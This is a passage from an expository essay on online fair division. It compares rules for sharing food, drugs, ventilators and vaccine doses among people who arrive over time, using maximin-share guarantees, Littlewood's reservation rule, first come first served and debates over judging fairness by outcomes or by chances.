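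He therefore defines weaker standards. A procedure is weakly proportional if each person who arrives to find a fraction $r$ of the cake's value remaining, with $k$ people still to be served, gets at least $r/k$ of the whole cake's value. It is weakly envy-free if nobody envies a piece handed out after their own arrival, and immediately envy-free if nobody envies a piece handed out between their own arrival and departure. It is order monotonic if arriving earlier never leaves anyone worse off.

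Walsh meets some of these standards by adapting the method in which one person cuts and the other chooses. The first person cuts a slice and waits. The next arrival either takes the slice and leaves, or declines it, in which case the cutter takes it and leaves. Whoever remains cuts the next slice. A cautious cutter makes each slice worth exactly a fair portion, because the cutter could end up with either that slice or a share of the rest. The procedure is weakly proportional and immediately envy-free, but it is neither weakly envy-free nor order monotonic.

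One of Walsh's examples shows how little these standards can protect a late arrival. Adapted to telescope time, the example has three astronomers sharing a 12-hour night. The first can use hours 6 to 12, the second hours 4 to 12, and the third hours 0 to 9. The first astronomer cuts off hours 0 to 8, which contain a third of the time they can use. The second takes this slice because it contains half of the time they can use. The first then cuts off hours 8 to 10, and the third takes that slice, getting only one of their nine useful hours.

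Walsh says one can argue that everyone is happy, since the third astronomer got all the useful time that remained. But if all three had been there at the start, the third could have had hours 0 to 4, the second hours 4 to 8, and the first hours 8 to 12, with four useful hours each. Weak proportionality doesn't count this loss because it compares the outcome only with what is left, a standard that might not satisfy someone who reaches a food truck after the baby formula has run out.

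In simulations with 2 to 64 people and 10,000 random cakes for each group size, the adapted method did reasonably well on average. With 8 people, the average value of a slice was within about 20 percent of what the ordinary version achieves with everybody present, and with 64 it was within a factor of two. The person with the least valuable slice did poorly in large groups, because at least one late arrival was likely to find little of value left.

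### Whole items and an opponent

For goods that come in whole items, the usual guarantee is a fraction of the maximin share, which is the value of the worst bundle when a person splits the goods to make that bundle as valuable as possible. *Online Fair Division* (Kulkarni, Mehta and Shahkar, 2025) shows that even a fraction cannot be guaranteed if the allocator knows nothing about later tastes.

Suppose two people will share 100 parcels. The first values all of them equally, so that person's maximin share is 50 parcels. The second wants only two particular parcels and has a maximin share of one. If the allocator gives the first person two or more parcels, the second may turn out to want two of those and get nothing. The allocator can therefore safely give the first person only one parcel, which is 2 percent of that person's maximin share. With 1,000 parcels it would be 0.2 percent, so no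 fixed fraction of the maximin share can be guaranteed to both people for every number of parcels.

This opponent is adaptive, meaning it sees what the first person took before choosing what the second will want. An opponent who has to fix everyone's tastes in advance, without seeing the allocator's random draws, is far weaker. If the allocator gives the first person 25 parcels (half the maximin share) drawn at random, both parcels the second person wants will be gone only 6 percent of the time. The weaker opponent is also a better model of most queues, because what people need rarely depends on which parcels the allocator drew for somebody else.

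In *Single-or-Sample*, Chawla, Huang and colleagues use this to prove the first guarantee for people whose tastes the allocator cannot foresee. With probability at least 0.423, everyone simultaneously gets at least 1/24 of their maximin share. The allocator needs to know how many people will come. The guarantee covers additive preferences, where a bundle is worth the sum of its items, and more generally submodular ones, where an item adds no more value to a bundle than to any part of that bundle. For example, a second loaf adds no more than the first.

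The rule has two moves:

- If some remaining item is worth at least 1/24 of the person's maximin share, the person takes the best such item and leaves. This barely hurts the others. In anyone else's split of the goods into $n$ bundles, losing one item spoils at most one bundle, and there is one person fewer to serve.
- Otherwise, the person ranks the remaining items from most to least valuable and divides the list into blocks. Each block has four items for every person expected in total, not counting those who took a single item. The allocator draws one item at random from each full block.

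The blocks protect the person being served, since the item drawn from one block is worth at least as much to them as any item in the next. They also protect everyone else by limiting the chance that any given item is taken. With 100 people and blocks of 400, each item has at most a 1-in-400 chance of being taken at each visit, so it has at least a 78 percent chance of remaining after 99 visits. Drawing one item per block also makes it unlikely that many of the items a later person wants will be taken together. For submodular preferences, the person ranks the items again after each draw by how much each would add to the items already drawn.

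People only say whether they will settle for one item and, if not, rank the available items. They don't have to state what the items are worth to them. Someone who lies may end up with less but can't break the guarantee for the others. An agency that rations by need has to verify claims to get the same protection.

The risk behind the 0.423 figure is uneven. In the proof, the last person's chance of getting too little may be as high as 37 percent, and the second-to-last person's 13 percent, while anyone with at least four people behind them has a chance below 1 percent. If many people have taken single items, the blocks may be very small late in the queue, and one draw can remove an item the last person was relying on.

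Chawla and colleagues offer two remedies. With 100 people, the allocator could skip 10 chosen at random, and the other 90 would then all be safe with probability at least 99 percent. A relief centre would be very unlikely to adopt that. The second remedy, planning for 110 people when 100 will come, looks much better. With a probability of about 99 percent, all 100 then get at least 1/24 of what they could secure by splitting the goods into 110 bundles.

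### How reliable a promise can be

Chawla and colleagues also prove that no rule can give everyone a fraction $c$ of the maximin share with probability $1 - c^2/5$ or more.

Suppose the allocator promises each person at least half of their maximin share. There are 100 people and 300 parcels, and the first person values every parcel equally. Their maximin share is three parcels, and half of that is 1.5, so the allocator must give them at least two. The other 99 people all want the same 100 parcels, which the opponent picked at random beforehand, and each of them needs one. There is an 11 percent chance that the first person's two parcels are both among those 100, which leaves 98 parcels for 99 people. So no rule can keep the promise more than 89 percent of the time in this example. The general formula has to cover every value of $c$, so it gives a looser limit of 95 percent.

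When the promise $c$ is smaller, the opponent has to use more parcels per person, and the chance that both of the first person's parcels matter to the others falls in proportion to $c^2$. Halving the promise therefore cuts the unavoidable risk to about a quarter.

At $c = 1/24$ the formula allows a success rate of 99.97 percent, far above the 42 percent that Chawla and colleagues prove. For additive preferences, Li, Wang and Wu close much of this gap in an appendix to *Randomized Algorithm for MMS Allocation of Chores with Online Agent Arrivals* (2026). For any fraction $x$ up to 1/15, they give a rule under which everyone gets that fraction of the maximin share with probability at least $1 - 85x^2$, which is 85 percent for 1/24 and 99 percent for 1/100. The bound on the failure probability is again proportional to the square of the guaranteed fraction, so only the constant is still in question.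 Another version of the rule gives the worst-served person at least a tenth of the maximin share on average.

The guarantee is much weaker for people who need items that go together. For example, a cook who can make only one of several recipes gets almost no value from a few ingredients for each. For preferences like this, Chawla and colleagues prove that if a rule's chance of success is fixed, the fraction of the maximin share it can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the queue grows. Their own rule for this case guarantees at most 1/6,000 of the maximin share, although they did not try to find the best constants.

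### When the allocator knows the types

Kulkarni and colleagues assume that everyone belongs to one of $k$ types, such as vegetarians or families with infants, and that the allocator knows how each type values every item but not how many people of each type will arrive. The allocator can then guarantee everyone $1/k$ of their maximin share with certainty, even against an adaptive opponent. Kulkarni and colleagues also prove that no rule can promise more than $2/(\sqrt{k}-2)$ of that share when $k$ is above 4.

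Zhou (2026), in *An Order-Optimal Square-Root Bound for Online Maximin Share Allocation with Known Types*, shows that the best guarantee is of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. Zhou's rule uses the same two steps as Single-or-Sample, but the allocator calculates which item to give away from each block, instead of drawing one at random, so that enough remains for any type that arrives later. Its proven guarantee exceeds $1/k$ only for lists of at least 457 types, so Single-or-Sample is better for most practical lists.

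An allocator who knows that there are at most six possible types can give two people their full maximin share if each person either wants an item or doesn't. With seven types, the guarantee drops to half. In one such case, there are four parcels, one type wants all of them, and the other six types each want a different pair. If the first person wants everything, the allocator can't give that person their maximin share of two parcels without risking that the second person wants exactly those two and gets nothing they want.

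Zhou also works out how much a list of $k$ types helps an allocator who can tolerate some failures. If the promise may fail with probability $\delta$, the best fraction is of the order of $1/\sqrt{k}$ or $\sqrt{\delta}$, whichever is larger. A list of 10,000 types therefore helps only an allocator who wants the promise to fail less than about once in 10,000 times.

Kulkarni and colleagues show that an allocator can give everyone nearly half of the maximin share with high probability if each person's type is an independent random draw from the same distribution and no type is too rare. The allocator doesn't need to know the distribution, but anyone who distrusts forecasts may also distrust the assumption that arrivals follow one. Chawla and colleagues also point out that listing in advance everything people might want is often impossible or impractical. A relief centre after an earthquake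 probably couldn't make such a list, though a clinic with a few standard treatments probably could.

The reverse problem, with a fixed group of people and whole goods that arrive one at a time, is harder still. Neoh, Peters and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division with Additional Information*, prove that an allocator who knows nothing about later goods can't guarantee any fixed fraction of envy-freeness up to one good, under which nobody would envy another person's bundle if one item were removed from it. Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division*, extend this to a weaker standard, which asks only that everyone would reach an equal share of the total value if they could add $k$ goods from other people's bundles. An adaptive opponent can shrink two people's margins until both want the same last good and whoever doesn't get it falls short. The result also rules out fixed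 guarantees for many envy-based and share-based standards, including the maximin share. A guarantee that shrinks as more goods arrive is still possible. Du and Sun (2026), in *Online Fair Division*, achieve one of order $1/\log(nm)$ for the weaker standard with $k = 1$, where $n$ is the number of people and $m$ the number of goods. Random draws that the opponent can't see allow a stronger guarantee for that standard, as Cohen and colleagues show, but do little for envy-freeness up to one good. Advance information helps, but *Online Maximin-Share Allocation with MMS Advice* (2026) proves that even if the allocator knows each person's total value and maximin share beforehand, no rule can guarantee more than $1/H_n$ of the maximin share, where $H_n$ is again the harmonic sum.

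### Small promises and large leftovers

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they are small and keeping them leaves a lot unused on ordinary days. On the 100-stop food bank route from earlier sections, about 250 people come, give or take 12. An allocator who ignored this and used the harmonic rule with a limit of 300 people would give the first person 16 percent of the truck, to guard against a day when only one person comes, which never happens. A believable minimum for the number of people would allow much larger guarantees, but it is also a forecast.

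Single-or-Sample can be just as wasteful. Suppose 100 people share 4,000 parcels and everyone values every parcel equally. An equal split would give each person 40. Under the rule, each person gets 7 to 10 parcels, which is at least four times what the guarantee promises, but 3,159 parcels, or 79 percent of the supply, are left over. The allocator knows who is last and could give that person the rest. This would eliminate the waste, but the last person would have more than 3,159 parcels while nobody else had more than 10.

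One reply is that the allocator can promise a smaller share and use another rule for the rest of the supply. The harmonic rule commits the whole supply only because it makes the largest possible promise. With a limit of 100 people, promising a tenth of the hindsight fair share instead of 19 percent commits 52 percent of the supply. The allocator can distribute the other 48 percent in any way, including by a forecast, and everyone still gets the promised tenth if the forecast is wrong. This guarantee suits food or money, where a small share is worth having, but is less useful to a patient who needs a full course of a drug.

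Promises based on the maximin share also guarantee nothing when there are fewer items than people. Any split into one bundle per person then leaves at least one bundle empty, so everyone's maximin share is zero, and an allocator who gives nobody anything has kept the promise. The Pittsburgh hospitals had far fewer doses than patients, so such a promise would not have helped them decide whom to treat.

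## The case for serving people as they come

Under nearly every rule so far, the allocator keeps something from people who are present for the sake of people who may never come. On another view, supply should go to present, identified needs, and the allocator should hold a unit back only if it is likely to do more good later. If later claims are no stronger than present ones, this view implies first come, first served, and the allocator meets each request in full until nothing is left.

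In the running example, this means giving 2 kg each at the first stop. The truck returns empty in both cases, but if 80 people come to the second stop, they get only 0.5 kg each.

An allocator who gives 1 kg each at the first stop withholds 40 kg from people who could have used it. If 80 people come next, they get the withheld food. If 20 come, the rest of the load is already as much as they can use, and the 40 kg reaches nobody. The allocator gives up a sure benefit for an even chance of an equal one. On average, people use 100 kg of the 120 kg load under this plan, 107 kg under projected proportional allocation and all of it under first come, first served.

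The rule is also easy to apply and to check. The allocator needs to know only who is present and what is left, and makes no forecast that anyone could dispute. *Allocating scarce medical resources during armed conflict* lists among the rule's advantages that it requires little information and protects existing relationships between doctors and patients. Hospitals often fill intensive care beds this way. Because the rule doesn't rely on predictions, claimants can't gain by persuading the allocator that a worse emergency is coming, though they can still gain by exaggerating what they need or by rushing to the front.

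### Littlewood's rule

Airlines have a precise way to decide when a reserve is worth keeping. In the early 1970s the British airline BOAC began to offer cheaper fares to passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead, to fill seats that would otherwise have flown empty. It then had to decide how many seats to protect for people who would book late and pay the full fare (McGill and van Ryzin, *Revenue Management*, 1999). Protecting too few would mean turning those passengers away, while protecting too many would leave seats empty. No fixed percentage worked for every flight, because booking habits varied with the route, the season and the time of day.

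In October 1972, Ken Littlewood of BOAC proposed in *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* that airlines maximize the revenue from a flight instead of the number of passengers. He argued that an airline should accept a discount booking as long as its fare is at least the revenue expected from holding the seat for a later full-fare passenger.

The same reasoning works for any supply that comes in units. Suppose the allocator has already set aside $y-1$ units for later claimants and is considering one more. That extra unit will be useful later only if at least $y$ such claimants come. If $D$ is the number who come, the allocator should hold the unit back only while

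$$P(D \ge y)\times \text{value later} \;>\; \text{value now}.$$

The chance on the left falls as $y$ rises, so the allocator can check units one at a time and stop at the first that fails the test. If the discount fare is £100 and the full fare is £250, the airline should protect a seat as long as the chance of selling it at full fare is above 40 percent.

Suppose a clinic has five courses of a drug and more than five moderately ill patients waiting. A course lowers a moderately ill patient's risk of death by 4 percentage points. Severely ill patients may arrive later in the week, and a course would lower their risk by 12 points.

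| Course held back | Chance that enough severe patients come to use it | Average benefit if held | Benefit if given now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90% | 10.8 points | 4 points |
| 2nd | 70% | 8.4 points | 4 points |
| 3rd | 40% | 4.8 points | 4 points |
| 4th | 20% | 2.4 points | 4 points |
| 5th | 5% | 0.6 points | 4 points |

The clinic should hold three courses and give out two. The total expected benefit is then 32 points, compared with 20 if it gives out all five at once and 27 if it holds them all.

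If the later patients would also benefit by only 4 points, the first course held would be worth 90 percent of 4, or 3.6 points, and each further course would be worth less, so the clinic should hold nothing. This is true whatever the forecast, because a probability can't exceed 1. When present and later claims have equal value and enough people are present to use the whole supply, the right reserve is zero. The allocator needs a forecast only if someone with a stronger claim may come later.

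Food complicates this because a person's second kilo is usually worth less to them than their first. Suppose everyone at the first stop has 1 kg and the allocator is deciding whether to hand out second kilos. If 80 people come to the next stop, a kilo held back will go toward someone's first, but if 20 come, it will be left over. If the two turnouts are equally likely, holding it back is worthwhile only if a first kilo is worth more than twice as much as a second. The argument for serving people as they come is therefore strongest when everyone present has an urgent need, and weaker when the allocator is topping up people who already have something.

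Littlewood's rule also takes no account of who benefits. If each kilo is worth the same and 80 people come to the second stop, the total is 120 kg whether everyone gets 1 kg or the first 40 people get 2 kg each and the rest get half a kilo each. Sinclair and colleagues would object to the second division, but nothing in the rule counts against it.

An airline can reasonably judge the rule by its average result. McGill and van Ryzin point out that airlines repeat booking decisions millions of times a year, so good and bad luck even out. An agency in a pandemic may make only a few large decisions, and it may prefer a somewhat lower average to a small chance of having nothing left at the worst moment. The original rule also assumes that early and late demand are independent. McGill and others later proved that a variant is optimal for two fares when the demands are dependent, under a mild condition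 on the dependence.

### When arrival order treats groups alike

Littlewood's rule supports first come, first served on grounds of efficiency. Two theorems show that first come, first served can also be the fairest rule for groups, when fairness is measured by the share of each group's requests that the allocator accepts.

Ma and Xu (2024), in *Promoting Fairness Among Dynamic Agents in Online-Matching Markets*, assume that an allocator has a fixed number of identical units and that each person wants one. People of each type arrive at random, at a constant rate all day. A rule's score is the expected number of people served divided by the expected number who come, for the type that does worst. With a single kind of resource, no rule scores higher than first come, first served, even if the allocator knows every arrival in advance.

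An allocator who serves people as they come refuses nobody while units remain, so no rule could serve more people in total. Because arrival rates are steady, the people who arrive in time are a fair sample of everyone who comes. Suppose a shelter has 10 beds, and 12 women and 8 men ask for one on an average night. The shelter fills almost exactly 10 beds on average, about 6 with women and 4 with men, so about half of each group gets a bed. Any rule that served women more often would have to serve men less often.

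Srinivasan and Xu (2022), in *The Generalized Magician Problem under Unknown Distributions and Related Applications*, drop the assumption that the allocator knows the rates. Their model suits a shared computer where at most one job arrives in each round. When a job arrives, the allocator learns how much capacity that type tends to use, but finds out the actual amount only after accepting it. A job uses at most one unit, so the allocator can accept one only while at least one unit remains. The jobs' total expected use is at most the supply $B$. Each type's probability of arriving is unknown but the same in every round.

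Under these assumptions, accepting every job while a unit remains guarantees the worst-treated type the highest acceptance rate that any rule can. If each job uses either a whole unit or nothing, this rule guarantees the same rate as contention resolution schemes do when requests come in random order, such as 87 percent for 10 units, but it does not require knowing the probabilities.

Serving jobs as they come gives every type the same acceptance rate over the day. Whether a unit remains depends only on earlier rounds, and the type of the next job is independent of them, so in any given round every type has the same chance of finding a unit free. Each type is also as likely to come late as early, so these chances average out to the same rate for all types. No rule can guarantee a higher rate, because there may be only one type. The rate then depends only on how many jobs the allocator accepts,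 and refusing one never allows it to accept more in total.

Both theorems assume that arrival patterns don't change. *Group-level Fairness Maximization in Online Bipartite Matching* (2020) makes the same assumption and acknowledges that it removes the need to reserve supply for groups that tend to arrive later, which are the groups a reserve is meant to protect.

Srinivasan and Xu show how badly the rule can do without the assumption. Suppose the supply is 10 units. Nine jobs arrive that each use a whole unit, followed by one that uses a unit with probability 99 percent. Then 1,000 tiny jobs arrive, which together would use a hundredth of a unit on average. By then there is only a 1 percent chance that a unit is left, so the allocator refuses almost all the tiny jobs, although it could have served all of them by refusing one large job.

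When supply is large, the allocator can prevent this and still serve people nearly as they come. It refuses each request at random with a fixed probability $\delta$, even when supply remains. Srinivasan and Xu prove that every type, including those that arrive late, then has an acceptance rate of at least $(1-\delta)^2$, with $\delta$ close to $\sqrt{\ln B/B}$ when $B$ is large. For a supply of 10,000 units, $\delta$ is about 3 percent and the guaranteed rate is about 94 percent, however arrivals change.

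If an allocator with one unit must fix in advance its probability of accepting a request in each round, the most it can guarantee is 50 percent for two rounds, 38 percent for three and 33 percent for four, and the guarantee falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows. If it knew the probabilities of later requests, it could guarantee 50 percent for any number of rounds.

First come, first served can also fail when arrivals are steady. With several kinds of resource that serve different people, Ma and Xu prove that a rule that never turns anyone away can guarantee at most half the best possible score, while a rule that sometimes refuses people can guarantee 63 percent. First come, first served can do much worse when groups overlap. A version of one of their examples has one unit and 99 groups. Each group has one type of its own and shares another with all the other groups, and every type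 has one arrival a day on average. First come, first served meets about 1 percent of each group's requests. An allocator with foresight who gave the unit to someone of the shared type whenever one came would meet about 32 percent. The example is less troubling than it looks, because the score counts the same unit 99 times, once for each group the recipient belongs to.

### Who gets to the front

John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, argue that waiting time has no moral importance in itself. They imagine that the US government announces it will distribute a scarce supply of the flu drug Tamiflu and appoints a commission to set the criteria by the end of the week. Frightened people start queuing on Monday. John and Millum doubt that the queue obliges the commission to serve people in that order, or even to give their waiting any weight.

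John and Millum compare two ways that a shopper with a few items can be served before you at a supermarket. If the shopper pushes in front of you, you feel wronged, but if they go through an express checkout that you can't use, you don't, although you were there first in both cases. John and Millum conclude that people have no general right to be served first, but they do have a right not to be set back by queue-jumping where a sufficiently just queue already exists, because everyone in it has accepted its rules.

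Announcing a reserve in advance weakens one argument against it. If people at the first stop have been told that the allocator will keep part of the supply for later stops, they have no grounds to complain that latecomers are taking what was theirs. They can object only that the reserve is a bad policy, for instance because the food may go to waste.

John and Millum still defend queues in many cases. When candidates are in similar circumstances, serving them in order of arrival is efficient and gives a more equal distribution than other efficient methods. It can also be as fair as a lottery if each person is equally likely to end up at any place in the queue. The theorems on steady arrivals rely on much the same condition, that no group tends to come later than another.

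Critics think this condition seldom holds. *Allocating scarce medical resources during armed conflict* warns that the rule favours people who are wealthy, powerful or well connected. Averbakh and colleagues note that marginalized people often can't submit requests quickly or at favourable times, and cite research showing that disaster relief often widens existing wealth gaps.

A small head start can change how much each group gets, even if nobody breaks a rule or pushes in. Suppose two groups of 10 people want the same 10 units, one per person. If every order of arrival is equally likely, each group gets 5 on average. If three people in one group hear about the supply early and arrive before everyone else, the other 17 people compete for the remaining 7 units. The better-informed group then gets 5.9 units on average and the other group 4.1.

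In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) evaluate eight simple principles and conclude that none is sufficient alone, so allocators must combine several. John and Millum cite them among writers who object to how waiting time works in practice, and reply that such problems don't settle whether it can be a just basis for allocation in principle. They add that lotteries share many of the practical disadvantages of queues. The Pittsburgh lottery for antibodies supports this point, since Black winners were much less likely than White winners to receive the drug they had been offered.

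Offsetting the head start some people have is easier than planning for unknown arrivals, because it doesn't require a forecast. An allocator can accept requests for a day before serving anyone, advertise in several languages or deliver to people who can't travel. These measures do little, however, for someone whose need hasn't arisen yet.

Serving present need also doesn't have to mean serving whoever has waited longest. *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources* (Filleul and Racine, 2025) discusses a proposal by Haustein and Jox that a mental health centre with more referrals than it can handle should take the most recent ones first. Filleul and Racine call the idea original and provocative, but think it has the same difficulties as other rules that experts deduce from principles.

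### Ventilators and second doses

The hardest cases for the rule are those where need moves from place to place, as it did when the Federal Emergency Management Agency rationed the national stockpile in spring 2020. According to Manshadi and colleagues, the agency tried to meet current needs while saving some equipment for later, but its decisions were inconsistent and opaque. They quote Casey Katims, Washington state's federal liaison: "We don't know how the federal government is making those decisions."

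First come, first served would have been a much clearer rule, but Manshadi and colleagues object that it can be unfair to patients in states where the need comes later.

Under Littlewood's rule, the agency should not withhold a ventilator from a patient who will die today without it in order to save the machine for a later patient who would benefit equally. But a state may order ventilators for patients it expects in two weeks, and filling that order only moves the reserve from a federal warehouse to a state one.

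Suppose the agency has 100 ventilators and two states each have a 50 percent chance of needing all of them in the next two weeks, independently of each other. If the agency ships the machines to the state that asks first, there is a 50 percent chance that patients there will need them. If it keeps them until patients fall ill in either state, the chance that they will be needed rises to 75 percent. Serving present need can therefore require the agency to refuse an early request. Waiting loses its advantage if the machines would then arrive too late, so the agency would need to know how quickly it could ship them.

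An allocator may also hold back supplies for people it has already begun to treat, as with a two-dose vaccine. When COVID-19 vaccination began in the United States in December 2020, federal officials held back doses so that people could get their second on time. In January 2021 they announced that they would release the reserve.

Suppose one dose gives 60 percent protection and a second, three weeks later, raises it to 95 percent. If protection from the first dose lasts and a late second dose works as well as an on-time one, the allocator should keep no reserve. A spare dose adds 60 percentage points of protection when given to a new person but only 35 when given as someone else's second dose, and the new person can have it three weeks sooner. This is true even if the next shipment is certain to be late.

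The answer can change if protection disappears after three weeks without a second dose. Holding a dose back then deprives a new person of 60 points of protection for three weeks. If the next shipment is late, the reserved dose saves someone else from losing all 95 points until the shipment arrives. With a 10 percent chance of a late shipment, holding the dose back is worthwhile only if the delay lasts more than about 19 weeks. With a 50 percent chance, a four-week delay is enough. The case for releasing second doses therefore depends on how long one dose protects people and how reliable deliveries are, so an allocator who serves people as they come has to estimate both.

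## Whether fairness is judged by outcomes or by chances

Each person at the first stop of the running example would get between 1 and 2 kg, depending on which of the five views is applied. In every row below, the allocator then shares whatever is left equally among the people at the second stop, up to the 2 kg each person can use. If 80 people come, this empties the truck in all five cases.

| First stop gets | Where the amount comes from | Second stop, if 20 come | Gap | Left over | Second stop, if 80 come | Gap |
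|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | Guarded-Hope; largest amount that is safe to promise everyone | 2 kg | 1 kg | 40 kg | 1 kg | 0 |
| 1.14 kg | Equal ratio of expected allocation to expected demand | 2 kg | 0.86 kg | 34.3 kg | 0.93 kg | 0.21 kg |
| 1.33 kg | Projected proportional allocation | 2 kg | 0.67 kg | 26.7 kg | 0.83 kg | 0.5 kg |
| 1.4 kg | Equal expected fill rate | 2 kg | 0.6 kg | 24 kg | 0.8 kg | 0.6 kg |
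| 2 kg | First come, first served | 2 kg | 0 | 0 | 0.5 kg | 1.5 kg |

Giving more at the first stop narrows the gap on a quiet day and widens it on a busy one. The largest possible gap is smallest at 1.4 kg, where it is 0.6 kg on either day. The 1.4 kg comes from equalizing expected fill rates, but it also minimizes the largest gap because everyone needs the same amount and the two crowds are equally likely. Under those conditions, the average fill rates match exactly when the second stop is as far ahead on a quiet day as it is behind on a busy one.

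The next table scores the same five amounts by four standards that researchers in the field defend.

| First stop gets | Least anyone could get | Expected minimum fill rate | Lowest expected fill rate | Lowest ratio of expected allocation to expected demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1 kg | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.14 kg | 0.93 kg | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1.33 kg | 0.83 kg | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
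| 1.4 kg | 0.80 kg | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 2 kg | 0.50 kg | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

A different policy scores highest in each column, so the best policy by one standard falls short by the other three. Projected proportional allocation isn't the best by any of them here, although it comes second by both measures of expected service. Its merit is that its guarantee holds for every pattern of demand, but that doesn't make it the best choice for this one.

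Judging by outcomes can lead to the amount at either end of the table. An allocator who wants the worst possible outcome to be as good as it can be will choose 1 kg. One who maximizes the average, over days, of the worst-served person's outcome will choose 2 kg. The two amounts that equalize expected service lie in between. So an allocator who judges by outcomes still has to decide how to weigh one day's outcome against another's, and averaging makes the choice depend on how likely each kind of day is.

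### The argument for outcomes

Sinclair and colleagues distrust expected amounts as a measure of fairness because this measure counts one unit for certain the same as a one-in-ten chance of ten units. Suppose ten people each want 10 kg of food and the allocator has only 10 kg. Giving each person 1 kg and raffling all 10 kg to one winner both give everyone 1 kg on average, but the raffle always leaves nine people with nothing.

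Manshadi and colleagues add that pandemics and hurricanes are rare, so the people caught in one see a single outcome. A state that ran out of ventilators in 2020 is not helped by the possibility that it would have done well in another epidemic. The researchers also point out that a rule can look fair on average even when every outcome is unfair, as in the raffle. The raffle and the equal split both have a lowest expected fill rate of 0.1, but the expected minimum fill rate is 0 for the raffle and 0.1 for the split.

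The two scores have a fixed order. If $F_i$ is claimant $i$'s fill rate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i F_i\big]\ \le\ \min_i\,\mathbb{E}[F_i].$$

On any day, the lowest fill rate is no higher than any claimant's fill rate. The average of the daily lowest fill rates is therefore no higher than any claimant's average fill rate, including the lowest.

The two scores are equal only if the same claimant is the worst served, or tied for worst, on every possible day. In the 1 kg row both scores are 0.50, because people at the first stop never do better than people at the second. In the 2 kg row both are 0.63, because people at the second stop never do better than people at the first. At 1.4 kg the scores differ, at 0.55 and 0.70, because the first stop is worse off on quiet days and the second on busy ones.

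Manshadi and colleagues therefore judge mainly by the expected minimum, but if two rules tie on it, they prefer the one with the higher lowest expectation, which is less biased against any particular claimant, such as the last to arrive. That seems right as a tie-breaker, but it doesn't settle the running example, where the expected minimum is highest at 2 kg and the latecomers bear all the risk. A wide difference between the two scores isn't good in itself either, since the raffle spreads the risk of losing evenly but still leaves nine people out of ten with nothing.

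### The argument for chances

Judging fairness only by outcomes doesn't work when the supply can't be divided. With one unit and two claimants, Averbakh and colleagues point out, no policy can guarantee both of them even a small fraction of their requests. The expected minimum fill rate is then zero under every policy, as with the single ventilator earlier, so by this measure always favouring the same claimant is no worse than any other policy.

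The economist Peter Diamond gave the classic argument for the coin in 1967, in response to John Harsanyi, who had argued that a society should rank its options as a rational individual ranks gambles. That theory requires the independence axiom, which implies that someone indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either of them and a lottery that picks one.

Suppose an allocator thinks it equally good for Ann or Bob to get a ventilator, and gives each of these outcomes the value $W$. If Ann wins with probability $p$, the lottery is worth

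$$pW+(1-p)W=W,$$

whatever $p$ is. On this reckoning, a fair coin is worth exactly as much as handing the ventilator to Ann. Diamond thought the coin was clearly better, because it gives Bob a chance, and concluded that the axiom shouldn't apply to choices like this.

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells a 1989 example from the economist Mark Machina, in which preferring a lottery has an awkward consequence. A mother has one treat and two children, Abby and Ben, and tosses a coin. Abby wins. Ben points out that his mother prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to either child outright, so she ought to toss again. If she agreed, she would have to agree after every toss, and nobody would ever get the treat. She replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance". Her answer is consistent if a chance someone has already had still counts. The Pittsburgh hospitals similarly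 barred patients who had lost the remdesivir lottery from entering again the next day.

Diamond's argument shows that a lottery is better than favouritism, but not that it is better than sharing, so the case for judging fairness by chances is weaker when the allocator can divide the supply. Some of that case remains even with divisible food, because in the running example no single amount given at the first stop treats both stops equally on both quiet and busy days. One stop will sometimes get less than the other, and the odds matter in deciding which one.

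### Counting days without demand

People who judge fairness by chances disagree about how to measure those chances. Manshadi and colleagues use the expected fill rate, and count a claimant who needs nothing as fully served. Averbakh and colleagues show that, under this convention, a claimant can have a high expected fill rate even if they receive nothing whenever they need something.

In their example, the allocator has $K$ units and there are two groups. Take $K = 101$. The first group always asks for 1 unit. The second asks for 100 units with a probability of 1 in 100, and otherwise for nothing, so each group asks for 1 unit on average. The allocator gives the first group its unit and never gives the second group anything. The first group's expected fill rate is 1. The second group's is

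$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times 0=0.99,$$

because it needs nothing on 99 days out of 100. The lowest expected fill rate is therefore 0.99, which looks nearly perfect, and it gets closer to 1 as $K$ grows. The ratio of expected allocation to expected demand is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second.

The example's 101 units are enough for everyone, so an allocator trying to maximize the lowest expected fill rate would serve both groups in full and score 1. The example therefore shows that a high score doesn't prove fair treatment, but not that pursuing the score leads to neglect.

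Suppose there are 100 units, the first group asks for all of them every morning, and the second asks for 100 on one afternoon in a hundred. The allocator can't raise the lowest expected fill rate much above 0.99, and can reach 0.99 by giving the first group everything every day. Under the ratio that Averbakh and colleagues prefer, the allocator would give the first group 50 units each morning and keep 50 for the second, so that each group receives half its expected demand. The first allocation seems wrong because the second group gets nothing when it comes, and the other seems wrong because 50 units go unused on 99 days out of 100.

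The objection also applies to the expected minimum fill rate, which Averbakh and colleagues don't discuss in their example. When the allocator with 101 units never serves the second group, the lowest fill rate is 1 on 99 days out of 100 and 0 on the remaining day, so its average is also 0.99. The two scores are equal because the second group is never better off than the first.

One fix is to average each group's fill rate only over the days when it asks for something, which would give the neglected group a score of 0. This wouldn't change the running example, because both stops have people waiting every day. The choice there between 1.14 and 1.4 kg depends on whether a busy day should count for more than a quiet one.

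Averbakh and colleagues argue for using the ratio of a group's expected allocation to its expected demand, which gives more weight to days when the group's demand is high. Over many independent days, the group's total allocation divided by its total demand approaches this ratio, while the average of its daily fill rates may approach a quite different number. A group that looked back over a year and asked what share of its needs the food bank had met would be dividing total allocation by total demand.

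### What people think of equal chances and unequal results

Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013), in *Just Luck*, ran what they believe was the first experiment on whether people judge the fairness of risk-taking by opportunities or by results. They asked both the people whose money was at stake and impartial spectators. Many cared only about whether opportunities had been equal, but most favoured some redistribution once the results were known. Many also distinguished between inequality due to luck and inequality due to choices.

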